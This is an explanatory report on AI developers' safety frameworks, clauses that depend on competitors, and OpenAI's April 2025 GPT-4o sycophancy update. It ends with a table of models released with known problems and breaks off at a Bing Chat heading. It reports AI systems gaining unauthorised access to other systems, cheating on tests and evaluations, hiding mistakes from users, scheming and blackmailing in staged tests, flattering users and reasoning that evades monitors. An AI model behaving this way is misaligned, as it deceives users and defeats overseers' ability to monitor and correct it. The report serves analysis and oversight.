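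Speed can also affect the search for warning signs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, a method it chose partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent testing organisation, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic was hurrying to inform the public, but a company racing to launch would face the same trade-off between speed and thoroughness.

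Automation may make thorough work cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents also need supervision. A monitor caught them cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Automation speeds up the search for a fix once good tests exist, but building those tests, finding the cause and waiting for long agent runs still take time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

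## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A thorough fix can take months, and whether a developer allows that much time depends partly on rules it set in advance. Several companies have set out such rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards that their most capable models need. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

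OpenAI and Anthropic have both since added clauses to their safety policies that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause lets it relax a duty when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's creates a duty that applies only when rivals are careful or far behind.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

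The exception comes under the heading "Marginal risk". If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
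- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a careless rival raises the danger for everyone and means OpenAI's precautions prevent less harm. If a terrorist can get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, a strict filter on ChatGPT protects few people.

The last condition would stop two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other in turn, since neither could go below the other. It is a much weaker limit when the rival has almost no safeguards. If OpenAI's precautions were at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rival's were at 0.2, this condition alone would allow OpenAI to cut its own to 0.21. The only other limit on the size of the cut is OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

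Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was more favourable. It argued that a promise to announce the change and share evidence was better than no promise, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. But it doubted that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, and considered the framework too vague to constrain the company in any case, because "sufficiently minimize" sets no level of assurance.

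OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders who review safeguards before a release, also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The four conditions do not apply to that judgement. A careless competitor could therefore tip a close decision without OpenAI announcing any change, although the company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

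OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only rivals that release a dangerous system, but the framework itself also covers rivals that only develop one. OpenAI would find it hard to confirm what a rival has built but not released.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its rule is simpler. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. The rule makes no exception when rivals are careless, though OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable.

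### Anthropic's earlier promise

Anthropic built its original policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would have to stop if they weren't ready. In October 2024 it reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

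Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused to put safety measures in place while the others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, which is also the structure of the formal models of racing firms.

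The announcement of version 3.0 adds three practical reasons. First, the capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the US government had moved towards promoting AI competitiveness. Third, the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, that describes the highest of RAND's security standards as "currently not possible".

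Race pressure explains only part of this. A company with no competitors would still find the thresholds ambiguous and RAND's top standard out of reach. But it could wait until it was able to meet the standard. Anthropic's argument against waiting depends entirely on what its competitors would do in the meantime.

Anthropic changed its policy when one of the old requirements was close to taking effect. Under the previous policy, it had to write a detailed case on misalignment risk once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so it was not simply avoiding the work. Under the new policy,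 Anthropic still publishes risk reports that cover misalignment every three to six months. But making a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

### What Anthropic promises when rivals are near

Appendix A of the policy lists the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic sets that bar very high. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly have doubled the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have done. The three scenarios are:

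- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.
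- **General upleveling.** A competitor has adopted a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix contains no commitment for the case in which a rival is close behind and its safety is poor or unknown. The formal models predict the strongest temptation to cut corners in this case, which may well be the usual one. One careless competitor is enough to remove the duty to match the others, because the evidence has to cover all of them. Suppose that five rivals are close to a highly capable model and each independently has an 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety. The chance that all five do so is about 33%.

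Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic would still pause in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, the company states that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or release in such cases. Anthropic says this was already true under version 3.0 and the new wording only makes it clearer. The wording does not oblige Anthropic to pause, and the company, like any other, was already free to do so.

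A different part of the policy applies when Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on this argument, its report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison influenced the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve the report. Like OpenAI's exception, this rule requires openness, but Anthropic does not promise to stay safer than the careless rival.

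### Which way doubt cuts

Companies usually know little about each other's precautions, so it matters what each policy requires when a company is unsure about its rivals. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

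| Policy | What triggers the strictest duties | What rivals' conduct can change | If rivals' conduct is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A capability threshold | Nothing, by Anthropic's later account | The duty applies |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | A "highly capable" model | Creates a duty to delay if rivals are far behind or all demonstrably safe | No duty to delay, but Anthropic may |
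| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | Allows weaker safeguards, on four conditions | The safeguards stay |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk above an acceptable level | No exception for rivals in the rule on release | The duty applies |

When competing developers are secretive, OpenAI's rule is on paper the stricter of the two voluntary policies, because its exception requires OpenAI to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are worse. OpenAI can hardly have done that if it really doesn't know how its rivals' standards compare with its own.

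The difference may matter less in practice, because both companies judge their own compliance and can rewrite their rules. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore lawfully change a rule on the day it would have stopped a launch, but it would have to publish the change.

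### Capabilities and warning signs

Nearly all of these duties depend on what a model can do rather than on whether it has misbehaved. The Preparedness Framework puts deception and sabotage of safeguards in a "research category", an area that OpenAI studies but doesn't treat as a threshold. If a model shows a tendency to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's listed response is to make sure the safeguards would still work on such a model, but this applies only if the model already has High or Critical capability in one of the three tracked areas.

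Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes from users. Under its framework, OpenAI might have to show that its monitoring could handle a model that does this, but it would not have to stop training or find out why the behaviour appeared. An equivalent discovery at Anthropic would belong in the next risk report, which has to describe the models' behaviour as well as their capabilities, but would not by itself delay a launch.

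OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to a duty to investigate. When OpenAI classifies an event as an AI safety incident, its response team must find the root cause, and the company then works on a longer-term solution. The framework sets no minimum time for this and does not require OpenAI to keep the model out of use until the work is finished. The framework also defines tiers for loss of control over a model. At the middle tier, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the top tier, monitoring cannot rule out that the model is escaping control. These tiers, too, describe what a model can do, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

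It makes sense to focus on capabilities because a misaligned model that can break into well-defended computer systems could do enormous damage, while a weak model that lies is a nuisance. Capabilities are also somewhat easier to test than alignment. A model can't score well on a hacking test without some ability to hack, although it can hide that ability by deliberately doing badly.

But a rule of this kind fails if the developer misjudges the capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring requirement also depends on capability, since it covers all RL on models at least as capable as Sol. Its rules for handling alerts are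 closer to a duty based on behaviour, because staff have to pause an activity if they can't quickly explain a serious alert.

Testing can also suffer when it has to fit between the end of training and a launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* alleges that OpenAI has rushed evaluations to avoid delaying releases. It recommends testing earlier with a safety margin, so that a model close to a threshold is treated as having reached it. Anthropic once specified such a margin but found it could not predict the right size. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than well. The three-month interval was a safety rule, so deadlines can make testing hasty even when they don't come from competitors.

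### The clauses so far, and OpenAI's rewrite

Neither company appears to have used its clause. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, and its public statements in 2026 describe it adding them. Anthropic wrote in versions 3.0 and 3.1 that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen. In November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to pretraining. None of the scenarios in Appendix A seems to have required this delay, so Anthropic appears to have been using the freedom it had spelled out in April.

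This is only weak evidence that rivals have not influenced safety decisions. OpenAI can take rivals' models into account without using its exception, and two of Anthropic's three commitments concern a capability level it had not announced reaching. A company can also respond to competition on matters the frameworks leave to its discretion, such as how long to investigate a model that hides its mistakes.

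In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach and signs that the forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in hacking, OpenAI had concluded that the framework no longer fitted its systems and was rewriting it, according to Constantin. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared the model Critical under the old version and set out the stronger safeguards this required.

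The capability threshold did have consequences. OpenAI paused work on Astra when it thought the model might have crossed the threshold, although the breach had given the company another reason to be careful. OpenAI had expected to update its framework first but did not do so in time, and no new version seems to have appeared by the beginning of December 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These requirements address the warning signs more directly than the framework does. It is not yet clear whether the new version will include them or whether it will keep the exception for careless rivals.

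### Can a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 depends on how one company's risk combines with another's, and that differs between misuse and misalignment.

An attacker who wants to misuse AI can choose the least protected model, so one company's pause achieves little if another sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The company that pauses also loses influence. Misalignment is different because each company's model is a separate source of danger. Suppose two companies' models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one company pauses and removes its own risk, that chance falls to 10%. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the other company's risk from 10% to more than 19%.

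A pause might greatly increase the danger from a rival if the rival relied on the pausing company's safety research or used the time to take the lead with a far more dangerous model. A pause of a few weeks seems unlikely to have that effect. Some of the formal models also predict that rivals slow down a little when one company holds back, which makes such a large increase even less likely. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger against stopping for years than against stopping long enough to investigate a warning sign. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's exception. If OpenAI's models could cause a disaster by themselves, weaker safeguards against misalignment would add to the overall risk however careless the rival was, and OpenAI's own conditions would rule them out.

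Another objection to version 3.0 is that Anthropic broke a promise. It had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it withdrew that promise before the hardest part applied. Anthropic openly says it chose to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It says the alternative was to define the safeguards for those levels so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have kept the promise in name only, and openly changing the policy is better. Anthropic also says it always meant the policy to be a living document.

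Still, an advance promise is valuable because it is hard to drop when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Rivals, employees and governments now have reason to discount the next one. This affects more than Anthropic's reputation because, in models where firms can stop, each firm's willingness to stop depends on how likely it thinks the other is to stop too.

The old policy's record is also some evidence that acting alone isn't futile. Anthropic reports that the policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, that it put the required safeguards in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost, and that other companies adopted similar frameworks and in some cases similar filters. But those companies might have done the same without Anthropic's example, and Anthropic expects the next levels to be far more expensive. It still puts weaker pressure on itself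 through the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it grades its progress. It says such goals are useful because safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Developers rarely describe race pressure inside their own companies so directly, though this statement doesn't show how often safety work is set aside.

### Rules for everyone

A rule that covers all developers would address the problem with a lone pause, which is that others carry on. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Countries would harmonise their rules so that developers could not benefit from the weakest, and small companies would be spared most of the work. Anthropic suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could do the same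 job by voluntary agreement.

Some common rules already exist. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI led OpenAI to publish its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines a severe incident as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But these rules mainly require a company to have a framework and publish it, and OpenAI still decides how much risk is acceptable. The White House accord, to which Gan applied his model of the race, is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

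Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its models and records, could supply the information companies need to keep safety promises that depend on their competitors. Anthropic, for example, can match its rivals' precautions only if it has strong evidence of what they are, and credible evaluators inside each company could provide some. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is an early example of this kind of evaluation, although it covers four claims about one company and does not compare companies.

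Suitable external reviewers will probably be hard to find under Anthropic's rules. Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous behaviour and know how such tests can mislead. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They receive a nearly complete version of a risk report and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic acknowledges that no established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of work. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. In late April 2026, Anthropic also gave its trust the power to request one.

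Audits give companies information about each other but don't by themselves stop anyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which could rise as safety techniques improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that its own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would let companies be careful without falling behind. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal developed a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called for common measures of progress and agreement on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. OpenAI published the proposal a few hours after Amodei presented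 proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct piece a probability of one in ten on average has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity is cheap to measure and hard to inflate by training for a particular exam. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that the figures are difficult to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a threshold while RL made its model a much more capable agent, and models also learn to reward hack during RL. Partly for this reason, OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity.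 The figures it published come from internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI suggests basing the criteria for passing the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This would connect a limit on development to something close to a warning sign. If a model learned to leave its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning, it would become harder to monitor, and its developer would have to fix the problem before building a more capable model. Competitors would face the same test at the same level, so the developer would lose less by taking the time to fix it. OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will always need some judgement, and it has left open who would enforce them and what part governments would play.

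## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. This was a more ordinary fault than the severe harms covered by the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published the same month. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Newspapers later interviewed employees about the decision to launch it, so this case is unusually well documented.

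*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it had potential. More worryingly, according to VentureBeat (2025), the model praised the clarity of a user pretending to have paranoid delusions.

The behaviour was a warning sign of misalignment because OpenAI's own rules discouraged it. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells the assistant to help users and not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time", as quoted in Fortune. Sycophancy also resembles reward hacking, because the model won people's approval without giving them the help that approval was supposed to indicate.

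### Five days in April

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller account.

- **24–25 April:** OpenAI rolled out the update on a Thursday and Friday.
- **26–27 April:** Users complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.
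- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **29 April:** It published its first explanation.
- **2 May:** It published the fuller one.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) described the new system prompt as a temporary fix. The rollback was more thorough, and it was easy because a previous version was ready to use. OpenAI reacted quickly once the problem was public, but its decision before the launch, when only its own staff had doubts, is better evidence of how it handled a warning sign.

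### How training rewarded flattery

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second account explains the mechanism.

To make an update, OpenAI takes a pretrained model, trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, so their weights affect how the finished model behaves.

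The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

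Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards what users like could therefore pass their tests separately but, when combined, make the flattering answer score higher.

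OpenAI did not publish the real weights, or an experiment comparing training with and without the new ratings, so outsiders can't check the explanation. It is plausible, though. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished in To Vima, researchers had already shown users millions of pairs of answers before April and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. This may be why earlier versions also flattered people, though less absurdly.

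### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had four main ways of checking an update, and none of them stopped this one.

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results were generally good, but the tests were too narrow to catch sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | They could block a launch, but they looked for other problems |
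| Trials with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some experts felt that it was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them |

The trial with users was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. Training had rewarded answers that people rated highly, and the trial measured, among other things, how highly people rated the answers, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. Anthropic's training on lookalike blackmail scenarios had a similar weakness.

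OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were working on related issues, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet turned their work into launch tests. It had tests for deception but used them mainly to track progress, not to block launches directly. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so such a test was feasible.

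Subtler flattery might not have drawn the complaints that exposed the problem. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected later models to be better at it and harder to catch.

### The launch decision

According to OpenAI, the company had to decide whether some testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who had noticed something its measurements missed.

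Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Engineers built many candidates for the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the trial with users, people preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

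OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the article places before the launch. Both accounts may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. But if the team had already identified sycophancy as a problem, OpenAI had a specific concern to test, and a few days spent comparing HH, the new version, with the previous one might have shown whether it was more sycophantic.

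OpenAI would probably have lost little by delaying the update, compared with delaying a major launch. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't plan to announce it, although Altman did so on X. Waiting would have postponed improvements in areas such as science and coding, along with the increase in use that HH seemed to bring. Neither OpenAI's accounts nor the Times investigation mentions a deadline or a rival's launch.

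### What OpenAI restored and what it promised

The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman had just written that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to an older version. The article in To Vima also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

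The choice of GG is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the launch of HH. The company could say that it had misread the evidence on HH, but it kept GG for its other abilities even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly acknowledged the fault. Earlier signs had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

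In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The most important promise was to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have stopped it. But OpenAI did not specify how serious the doubts had to be or who would decide, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was keeping the promise.

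Fixing the sycophancy properly was harder than changing the system prompt. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully. She also said that an earlier attempt to reduce made-up facts had led models to hedge compulsively.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o that October. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These tests measured how a model handles a crisis, so they are only indirect evidence about sycophancy. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit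 That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. The chatbot offered no source of help in response to a quarter of the more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response.

### Engagement and rivals

The evidence that user engagement influenced the launch is fairly strong. In early 2023, under Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, OpenAI began measuring how often people used the product. Turley told the Times that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

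OpenAI may have sincerely regarded people's return to ChatGPT as a sign of quality. Its spokesperson said the company tracks this because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. However, OpenAI already had reason to doubt this. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. But the result suggested that frequent use was a poor measure of how much ChatGPT was helping people.

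The direct evidence about competitors dates from after the April update. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He added that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman went further and declared a "code red". *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that OpenAI would delay other products, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation. Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October.

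These messages show that competition made OpenAI want a more appealing chatbot, and that in October managers saw the safer model's cooler tone as part of the problem. They don't show that the company weakened its safeguards in response. OpenAI improved the model's handling of users in distress that same month. It also let customers choose a friendlier personality, but Altman said this was possible because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

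The messages also don't explain the launch of HH six months earlier. OpenAI would probably have launched it even without Google or Anthropic close behind, because a company with no rivals would still have wanted people to come back and would have had the same gap in its tests. Competition may have made growth more urgent, but none of the employees quoted in the Times attributes the April decision to it. Secondary reports can make the motive look clearer than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says management approved the update to prioritise engagement, but the Times wrote only that performance metrics had won out over the testers' impressions.

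### Retirement and lawsuits

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but users protested so strongly that it soon gave paying subscribers access again. In October 2025 Altman acknowledged that the model was harming some users, but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its public reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. According to people briefed on the decision, cited in To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that they had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. OpenAI kept the model available to software developers.

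More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the model's removal or related demands. One user credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. Much of the pressure against a thorough fix therefore came from customers who liked the faulty behaviour, and a company with strong rivals has more reason to fear losing such customers.

In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases against OpenAI over suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing, and by June there were at least 18 related cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Some complaints allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024 to get ahead of Google. That allegation concerns race pressure but not the April update. Florida became the first state to sue in June. Eight more followed on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's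 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), and Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion. OpenAI has contested liability. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, it blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The April update was in use for a few days, and several of the deaths in these cases came months after OpenAI withdrew it. Alice Carrier, whose mother is one of the plaintiffs, died in July 2025. If the claims about such cases are right, the harm came from versions that OpenAI kept. Oregon goes further and alleges that the company "deliberately engineered" sycophantic responses to hook users. OpenAI has described the April update as a training mistake, and the Times investigation supports that for HH. The decision to keep GG is harder to explain as a mistake, and a trial could reveal the internal messages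 about that decision.

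## Models released with known behavioural problems

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but in the five cases below, the developer kept its model available after a warning sign had become public. In four of them, all since 2025, the developer had itself described the problem by the time the model launched.

A fair judgement of a developer's response depends partly on what it knew before release. If it didn't know about the problem, the fault lies in its testing. If it knew and released the model anyway, it judged the problem tolerable, and that judgement may have been wrong or self-serving. If it first trained the model to reduce the behaviour, outsiders need to know whether the training removed the cause, which is hard to establish even in controlled experiments. Some models fall into more than one of these categories because the developer fixed one problem and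 left another.

| Release | Warning sign | Who found it | Known before launch? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Insults, threats and declarations of love | Trial users, then the public | Users had reported similar behaviour | Limits on the length of chats |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Cheating on software tests | Anthropic | Yes | Partial fixes, disclosure, advice to customers |
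| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Scheming against its developer, blackmail in staged tests | Apollo Research and Anthropic | Yes | More training for the first, disclosure of the second |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Cheating, false reports, exceeding its permissions | OpenAI and METR | Yes | Disclosure, advice to supervise it |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Reasoning that reveals less to monitors, simulated attacks | OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Yes | Monitoring, restricted access |

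### Bing Chat

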